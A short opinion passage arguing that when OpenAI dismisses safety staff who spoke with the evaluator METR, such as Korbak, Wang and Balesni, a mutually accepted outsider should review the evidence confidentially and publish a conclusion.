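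A company needs to be able to dismiss safety staff who mishandle information. Making them immune would be unfair to other employees and would give anyone who wanted to steal information a reason to join the safety team. But when a company dismisses an evaluator's main contact, it has an interest in the dispute it is judging. It could ask an outsider whom both sides accept, such as a retired judge, to read the policy, the messages and the approvals in confidence and publish only a conclusion. OpenAI could still do this for Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Their former colleagues would then learn whether talking to METR was the reason for the dismissals, without anyone having to publish a design.
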